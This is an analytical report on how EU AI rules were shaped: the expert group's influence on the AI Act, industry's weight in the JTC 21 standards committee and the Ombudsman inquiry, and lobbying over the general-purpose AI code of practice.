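The two philosophers praised the plan to check AI systems before they go on sale, but thought it a mistake to limit the checks to "high-risk" sectors. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), also a member of the group, welcomed the White Paper.

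The group disbanded in July 2020 after producing a voluntary checklist for companies and a report on healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. According to DIGITALEUROPE's summary, the report found that Europeans were already well protected and that the main obstacles to AI in those fields were a lack of skills, data and infrastructure. If the summary is fair, the group's final views were close to industry's.

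On its website, the European Commission calls the group's work "central" to its approach to AI and says that the idea of trustworthy AI and seven requirements from the guidelines guided its legislation. The philosophers' complaint could still be right, because the Commission could have adopted the group's vocabulary but left out many of its specific proposals. The Commission also had reason to exaggerate the influence of a panel it had appointed.

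In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which was to sort uses of AI by risk and ban a few of them. The group had recommended the risk-based approach, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*.

| Use of AI | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | Recommendations, June 2019 | Proposed AI Act, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass scoring of people | A danger to freedom; ideally an opt-out | Ban | Ban on harmful or unfair scoring by public authorities |
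| Identifying people by face or other biometric data | Strong concerns unless clearly justified | Stronger limits | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that passes for human | People should know or be able to find out | Compulsory disclosure | Compulsory disclosure, with exceptions |

Three of the four uses on the original list reappeared in the proposal as legal obligations or bans, though with exceptions that Metzinger and Bergmann might not have accepted. The proposal also banned some kinds of manipulation, which were not among the four. This doesn't prove that the group had much effect, because citizen scoring had few defenders in Europe and the Commission could easily have banned it without consulting the group's 52 experts.

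The proposal left out the fourth use, autonomous weapons, because it didn't cover military AI. Metzinger attributed this to the arms lobby in his interview with Forschung & Lehre, but he also recalled that some members had wanted to leave the matter to national governments. The EU's treaties make national security the responsibility of the member states, which could explain the exclusion without any lobbying.

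The Commission could be this selective because it needed the group much less than CMS needs the RUC. It faced no annual deadline like the one for Medicare's fees, could consult anyone it liked and was free to leave a subject out. An acceptance rate for the group's advice would be hard to calculate, because many of the recommendations were too broad for anyone to say whether the Commission had followed them. The wording of an ethics guideline also can't be checked against an outside measure, as the length of an operation can.

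The group probably influenced timing and vocabulary more than the law. Anyone who lost an argument in the group could make it again to the Commission, the Parliament and national governments. That helped Pachl's side on scoring, but companies could do the same and had more money for it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Byte by byte* (November 2023) that technology companies had disproportionate access to decision-makers during negotiations on the Act. It concluded that they had largely kept new requirements off foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The negotiations had not yet ended, and the final Act did impose some requirements on such models.

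The legislators also extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, which the Commission hadn't proposed. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, according to Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, 2025).

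## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

The AI Act bans only a few uses of AI and mostly deals with "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps to run a power grid. These make up an estimated 10% to 15% of all AI, according to *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. A company may sell a high-risk system in the EU if it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

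The Act's requirements are broad. For example, the risk that remains after a company takes precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, or how much bias a recruitment system may have. The EU left such details to JTC 21, a joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Companies send many of its experts. JTC 21's standards have legal effects once the Commission accepts them, whereas the expert group of 2018 could only advise the Commission.

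### From the law to a listed standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set out only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The approach suits physical products. For example, a toy standard can limit how fast a soft toy may burn, and a laboratory can measure that speed. The AI Act is the first EU law to rely on harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights as well, and there is no equally simple test of whether a recruitment system treats people fairly.

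A standard normally goes through these stages:

1. The Commission requests it. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI. It left out ETSI, the third recognised European body, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.
2. Experts in JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, draft the text by consensus in one of five working groups.
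3. The national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which they collect comments and vote on the draft.
4. JTC 21 revises the draft, and the national bodies vote again.
5. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
7. Any company that follows the listed standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

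The European Parliament or a member state can object even after the listing. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, which covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its systems comply. Its public enquiry ran from October 30, 2025, to January 22, 2026. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 organisations with partner or liaison status could comment alongside the participating countries.

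Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a company can try to show compliance another way. But the European Ombudsman pointed out in a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following the standard can be the only way in practice. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, and few will want to defend their own method when a listed standard is available.

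### Two court rulings

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though private bodies write it. It also held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and check the final draft before listing it.

The Court added a right of access in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of several standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused, because standards bodies sell their standards and hold the copyright. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people should be able to read the law freely. An American advocacy group is now making a similar argument in its lawsuit over the AMA's billing codes.

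Neither ruling gave the public access to records of the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court took no position on whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The European Commission argues that it may not, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission lists it, so there is no overriding public interest in disclosing these records, and because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. This is a coherent reading of the case law, but it means the public can read a weak requirement without being able to find out who asked for it.

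### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who described themselves as members or whom other members described that way. It added a few more from conference programmes and similar sources, for a total of 143.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
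| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together had 78 people on the committee, or 55% of its members. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which seemed to have only one person on it. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The European Commission has described JTC 21's membership in two different ways. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical work. It also said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts but that nobody had official figures on whom they represented. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, based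 on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

Corporate Europe Observatory's sample leaves out at least 57 people. If all of them worked for companies or consultancies, such members would make up about 68% of 200 members, and if none did, 39%. The group sees no reason to think that some kinds of members are more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. But a consultant can win clients by advertising a place on the committee, while a civil servant has little to gain from it. The group also couldn't confirm everyone's claim to be a member.

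The questionnaire is also hard to assess, because its results are on an internal platform and the Commission didn't say how many experts had replied. Experts who care about the balance of interests may have been more likely to reply.

Industry's share also depends on who counts as "independent". Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies because they may be speaking for corporate clients, but a self-employed consultant filling in a form might well choose "independent". If all 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample did so, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Both claims of a majority could therefore be true of the same committee.

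The membership register can't settle the matter because it shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Consultants also don't have to name their clients publicly. Outsiders don't even know who the members of JTC 21 are, whereas the dispute over the RUC was about how to classify doctors whose specialties everyone knew.

Even an accurate count of members would not distinguish those who write the text from those who never speak. An official active in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep up with the work and at most five write the standards. Drafting often starts with an open call for contributions. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, a company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it and give everyone else their starting point. The specialty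 societies have a similar advantage at the RUC, where they propose the first number.

### Where the votes are

Experts in the working groups speak for themselves and their employers, but the national standards bodies cast the votes. Each body decides its position in a national committee on AI, which companies can generally join by paying a membership fee. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several committees. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries, who all reported to the same manager, backed the same point and gave the appearance of consensus.

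Some national bodies publish their committees' membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory's figures for these are firmer than its LinkedIn count. Industry held more than half of the places in all three countries it examined:

| National committee | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |
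| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | – | Fewer than the branches of Philips |

Three countries can't represent all of Europe, but the French committee is among the most influential. A national body has to agree on a position before it votes, so an argument that companies win there never has to come up in JTC 21.

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They have to present the position their national committee agreed on, but an expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that a delegate can still have considerable influence through tone and timing, for instance by abstaining in a way that encourages others to object. Microsoft also hosted JTC 21's plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue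 and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university. Such hospitality could encourage the cultural capture Kwak described, but nobody has shown that it changed a standard.

EU law entitles four interests to a place in the process, and the EU pays an organisation to represent each. The grants below are annual averages and cover all standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Interest | EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
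|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

None of the four can vote, but they can still change a text, because working groups decide by consensus and the group's leader judges when there is one. This gives Small Business Standards considerable influence over two of the most important standards, but it represents businesses, some of which sell high-risk AI. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi described attending the meetings and consolidating everyone's feedback as a full-time job. A member from another non-profit said it had taken nine months to get access to the documents.

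This is still better than the RUC, where patients and taxpayers have no seat. But the RUC's specialties compete for a fixed budget, which gives them a reason to oppose one another. AI companies have no such reason, because a lenient testing requirement saves money for all of them.

### The attempt to adopt ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest known case of companies trying to shape one of these standards began outside Europe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint AI committee, SC 42, chaired by a vice president in Huawei's research arm. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its editor worked for Microsoft and later also became JTC 21's editor for quality management.

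European standards bodies often adopt international standards unchanged. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were copies of ISO's and 81% of CENELEC's were copies of the IEC's. CEN and CENELEC have agreed with the international bodies to give priority to international standards that meet European legal and market needs. An expert who sat on both AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to become the AI Act's quality-management standard. A company that already followed it could then have met that part of the Act with almost no extra work.

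However, in ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment system wrongly rejects older applicants, for example, the company might risk a lawsuit or bad publicity. That risk is small if the applicants are unlikely to find out, but they are harmed either way. The expert on both committees said that ISO/IEC's definition would have let companies trade off human rights against profit.

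JTC 21's members argued about this for more than a year before agreeing to write a European standard and go through the international one line by line, keeping what fitted. The European Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality-management requirement because of its concept of risk and its different overall purpose. Smith explains that in the standard that replaced it, quality means compliance with the whole Act.

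Companies can have innocent reasons for preferring the international text. A company that sells in 50 countries would rather follow one standard than several, and so would many of its customers. The account of the companies' campaign also comes from an anonymous source, but the mismatch is much better documented. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, described it on the record, and the Commission reached the same conclusion.

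The episode is best understood as an attempt at influence that a review stopped. The review worked because the Commission could compare the standard with a legal text that the companies hadn't written, and because the two visibly differed in how they defined risk. It would be harder to spot a standard that used the right definition but set an easy test. Members of SC 42 hadn't questioned ISO/IEC's definition until it came up in JTC 21.

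Companies could also influence the European standards through international ones. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. Seven of those international standards had a named editor, and six of the seven editors represented companies. The quality of the texts can't be judged from who edited them, but companies have often written the first version before European civil society groups see it. The four EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and joining would mean paying for a second set of meetings.

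### How the Commission reviews the standards

In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its science service, the Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

Assessing the draft AI standards in-house removed one conflict of interest. The Commission had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards in other fields, but the firm has clients in the industry and several people in JTC 21. The Commission confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory that Ernst & Young would not be involved in assessing the AI standards.

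The Commission also has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They explain the law and warn the experts about drafts that would fail, but they don't write or vote. This avoids waiting years for a standard that the Commission then rejects. But some of them will also help to judge texts they have advised on since the first draft, which may make it harder for them to reject those texts.

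The reviewers use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be consistent with EU law and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product, not the company's competence or resources. Hallensleben acknowledged that standards bodies tend to specify a process instead of an outcome, which makes the outcome harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a standard that lists steps for detecting and reducing bias in a dataset. A company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates.

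The checklist should catch vague or contradictory standards. It is less useful for judging whether a standard is strict enough, because the Act doesn't set a maximum level of bias or error to check it against. No one yet has an outside measure of "acceptable" risk comparable to the records of how long surgeries take.

The Commission's strongest alternative to JTC 21 is to write the rules itself. Article 41 of the Act lets it issue common specifications if the harmonised standards are late or inadequate. This resembles CMS's power to choose its own values, and the Commission seems as reluctant as CMS to use it. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. It thought guidance might fill the gaps left by late standards.

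The Commission has good reasons to be reluctant to write its own rules. A dozen officials can review a draft much more easily than they can write one, and companies would probably attack a text written without their input as unworkable. But the threat of writing its own rules gives the Commission some power over the committee, and that threat is weaker if companies don't expect the Commission to act on it.

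It is too early to say whether the Commission will defer to JTC 21 as CMS does to the RUC, because the Commission has so far ruled out only one international standard and listed only one European standard.

### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The organisation wanted the Commission to introduce rules for standards bodies similar to those for its own expert groups. Under these rules, the Commission would publish experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

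JTC 21 has strict confidentiality rules. Under its code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said something in a meeting, or which organisation that person came from, unless it is in the official minutes. CEN and CENELEC also do not share working documents with outsiders. One member told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that members could not even discuss who was on the committee, although many mention their membership on LinkedIn.

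The European Commission rejected the comparison with expert groups. Those groups help it prepare laws and policies, while CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. Members of expert groups must also declare they have no conflict of interest. If the same rule applied to JTC 21, the Commission argued, companies that provide AI systems couldn't take part, and the committee would lose expertise it badly needs. Publishing the membership and documents might also damage CEN and CENELEC's business model.

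The argument about losing expertise is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own expert group on AI, which included many company representatives who didn't have to declare their interests. Corporate Europe Observatory was also asking consultants to disclose their clients, not to leave. Disclosing that someone works for Microsoft doesn't reduce the expertise they can contribute.

The business model is a stronger reason to withhold drafts, because fewer people would pay for a standard if a nearly identical draft were free. Publishing who attended the meetings would not reduce sales. The Commission also cited data protection, which CEN and CENELEC could address by publishing the number of experts from each organisation without naming anyone.

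Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. She noted that the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory it wasn't responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produced them. This seemed hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings. In its reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for assessing the final drafts, but maintained that the standards bodies decided the technical content. In April 2026, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified a good deal, but she still wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to make the process more transparent.

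The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

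The decision is good evidence that the Commission's review is more than a formality, because Anjinho's team inspected internal documents that outsiders can't see. It does not rule on whether companies dominate JTC 21. Her powers cover EU institutions, not private standards bodies, and her suggestions aren't binding. Still, the complaint got further than the Georgia doctors' lawsuit over the RUC.

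### Late standards and a postponed law

JTC 21 was supposed to finish the standards well before companies needed them. It missed the first deadline, and the EU eventually changed the law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act, with high-risk rules due to apply from August 2026 |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
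| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules; CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission lists EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21 down because they preferred to do the work in ISO. At least one expert in Wei and colleagues' 2024 interviews had raised a similar suspicion about standards bodies. The companies had a motive, since late standards gave them more time and a stronger case for relying on international ones. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. But the companies could have caused that delay without intending to, by arguing for the standard they wanted.

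The delay also has more ordinary explanations. The Commission made its first request 14 months before the EU published the Act, so the experts began drafting standards for a law whose wording could still change. The revised request came two months after the original deadline. Nobody had written harmonised standards on fundamental rights before, very few people were doing the writing, and the problems the Commission found in February 2025 took time to fix.

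JTC 21 also seems to have taken on too much. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects that weren't directly linked to the Commission's request. Together these causes could probably explain the delay without sabotage, though they don't rule sabotage out.

Not every company benefits from late standards. A large developer with its own legal department can prepare for the Act without them, but a small one may have little other guidance. When the law is delayed, a company that has already spent money on compliance also loses some of its advantage over competitors that have not.

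The emergency measures of October 2025 could have made capture easier. The board asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active, which favours organisations that can pay someone to work on standards full time. It also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the second national vote if the first had been positive. JTC 21 would then deal with comments from the public enquiry in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Those comments would therefore not change the text that companies would first use.

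CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and they don't seem to have needed it for EN 18286. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal vote on that standard ended in June 2026.

The Commission meanwhile proposed that companies should have to follow the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and other support were in place, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described the plan that December. This was fair to companies that needed guidance, but companies with people on the committee could have put off their own obligations by drawing out an argument over a draft.

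Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in areas such as recruitment and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as toys. Slow drafting no longer postpones the rules automatically, though companies could ask for another extension. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the legislators blamed the delay on the late standards and on the member states, which had been slow to set up the national authorities and assessment systems that the Act requires.

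EN 18286 has given companies a presumption of conformity since October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard mainly covers one article of the Act, on how companies organise their compliance, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". Standards on risk management, logging and other subjects are to follow. The cybersecurity standard went out for public enquiry in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives its expected publication date as January 2027, after which the Commission still has to assess it.

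## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A company that offers one in the EU must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale dangers to safety, fundamental rights or society), test the models, secure them and report serious incidents. A model normally counts as one of the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

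These obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, before there was a harmonised standard for meeting them, so companies can follow a voluntary code of practice instead. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had independent experts write the code and let companies comment on it. At the RUC, by contrast, doctors' societies propose the values and doctors vote on them. The code therefore gives some idea of how much influence companies keep when independent experts do the drafting.

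### Thirteen unpaid drafters

The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chairs of four working groups. The AI Office chose among the volunteers based on their expertise, independence and ability to run a large drafting process. Chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any interest related to the code. The AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs, all unpaid.

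| Working group | Subject | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald |
| 3 | Reducing systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake |

Companies, campaign groups, rights holders' organisations and academics could join the plenary, which discussed the drafts. Nearly 1,000 people attended its first online meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). A consultation had already drawn almost 430 submissions, which the chairs used to write a first draft. The AI Office then planned three rounds of discussion, each with two weeks for written comments, and hoped to have the final code after nine months.

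This arrangement denied industry the advantage of making the first proposal, which it often has at the RUC and in JTC 21. Companies had to persuade somebody else to change a text. But the chairs were volunteers with a short deadline and a lot to read. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had mainly worked on refining the commitments, not on making the parts clear or fitting them together.

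### Who could talk to the chairs

Model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models, had their own workshops with the chairs in each round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) explains that this was because the code is mainly for them. This is reasonable, since only the providers know whether a proposed test is practical. The discussions followed Chatham House rules, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. To make up for this, the AI Office promised to share minutes with everyone in the plenary.

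In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the workshops were a form of privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with participants and on companies' lobbying papers. A little over 30 organisations, including 15 American companies, were reportedly invited to speak to the chairs at the workshops. About 350 others were not, and some of them told the campaigners that they never received the promised minutes.

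In the meetings open to everyone, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They sometimes had to request a speaking slot before they had seen the document. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, who had unsuccessfully asked for a full list of participants, wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

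Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were heavily outnumbered, but most of the other participants had far less opportunity to speak to the people writing the text.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access. The denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement, which offered providers the workshops in addition to the meetings open to everybody. The Commission could have defended the extra access more easily than it could deny it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the AI Act didn't oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all, so the arrangement could be seen as a compromise.

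Before the complaint, the chairs, Oliver and colleagues, had promised when presenting the first draft to make the process as transparent and accessible as they could. They published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on a website with an explainer and answers to common questions. This made the text easier to follow but did not show what companies had said about it, as minutes would have.

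In June 2025, shortly before the code was finished, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access. If this is true, the companies could press for changes when other participants could no longer respond.

The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the contractors that supported the drafting: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns a good deal from generative AI services. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

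According to participants, the contractors collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. That gave them some influence, because busy volunteers may well rely on a summary. Nobody has shown that a summary was slanted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic. The Commission kept Ernst & Young out of its assessment of AI standards, and it could also have looked for contractors with fewer such ties for the code.

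### What companies won and lost

Unequal access matters most if it changed the text. Because the AI Office published every draft, outsiders can compare what companies asked for with what they got, which is impossible for most of JTC 21's work.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess | Optional in most cases | Companies must consider it, then decide whether it is a systemic risk for their model |
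| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to get adequate information | No specific commitment |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, plus a ban in the terms of use |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence of influence. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The second introduced a category of additional risks that companies could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to move into that category, and the third draft moved it there. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the identical wording as a sign that the two rivals coordinated. Both may simply have copied the same trade association's paper, which would be a more ordinary kind of coordination.

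The chairs could have had a legal reason for the change. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could also have justified keeping discrimination on the list. The companies' papers contained legal arguments as well as warnings about innovation. The drafts do not show whether the chairs were persuaded or gave in to pressure.

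Civil society groups wanted the compulsory list to be longer. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, objected that the third draft made measures against violations of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also protested.

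They got part of what they wanted. The final code names four risks that every maker of an advanced model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For other dangers, including discrimination and child sexual abuse material, a company must use a structured process to identify which are systemic risks for its model. But the company decides, and if it finds no systemic risk of discrimination, it has no further work to do on discrimination under this chapter.

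On copyright, the companies objected most to a commitment to check datasets they had obtained from others. Google and Microsoft argued that this would reverse the burden of proof by making them show that they had complied with the law. The final code does not include this commitment. Authors' groups wanted, but didn't get, a list of every copyrighted work used in training, since writers can't complain about a company using their books if they don't know about it.

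Rights holders did better on the rules for model output. Under the third draft, companies only had to make reasonable efforts to prevent infringing output, but the final code commits them to technical safeguards. It also requires them to stop their web crawlers from bypassing paywalls and from visiting sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers. The companies had fought harder over copyright than over anything else, according to someone from a non-profit that followed the negotiations, so these were real losses for them.

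Industry also lost on outside evaluation. The same person said that companies had resisted it, though less fiercely. Under the final code, independent evaluators must normally test an advanced model before its release, in addition to the company's own staff. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the company has searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can test these models. The company also chooses the evaluator, which gives the evaluator some reason to be lenient.

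The code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it defines its criteria and justifies them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. But they also note that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself says relatively little about. Companies writing the code themselves would probably have left out many of these measures.

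### The option not to sign

The code is voluntary, so companies could also influence it outside the workshops by threatening not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative thought that if the companies didn't sign, the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The drafters therefore had to write a code that the companies would accept.

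A simple example shows why even an entirely independent drafter might give way. Suppose that six companies make advanced models. A strict code would commit each signatory to ten useful measures, but only three companies would sign it. A milder code has seven measures, and all six would sign. (The numbers are invented.)

> Strict code: 10 measures × 3 companies = 30
>
> Milder code: 7 measures × 6 companies = 42

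The drafter achieves more with the milder code, although the strict one would have achieved 60 if every company had signed. Companies can push the drafter toward the milder code by threatening not to sign, without bribing or misleading anyone or holding a seat on the committee. Specialty societies have no comparable threat, because a surgeon can't reject a relative value and keep treating Medicare patients at a different one.

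The example omits that a company that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does, which could cost more than signing. But in spring 2025 this was a distant prospect, because the Commission couldn't enforce these rules until August 2026. The reward for signing was also limited. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the code gives no presumption of conformity, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A harmonised standard does give that presumption once it is listed in the Official Journal.

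The Commission could respond to a boycott by issuing common rules itself if the code wasn't ready or was inadequate. The political climate made this less likely. Virkkunen promised in February 2025 that the code would create no "extra burden", and in April the US government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing it, as Euronews (2025) reported. Companies that expected the Commission to avoid conflict had little reason to worry that it would impose its own rules.

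The final code appeared on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 companies that have signed the whole code.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 21 others |
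| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

The online chronology *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records Meta's refusal to sign. Meta had called the code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper on the second draft. Apple and Hugging Face, which were reportedly listed for the providers' workshops, are not among the signatories either. xAI did not sign the chapters on copyright and transparency, so it avoided those commitments but must still meet the legal obligations some other way.

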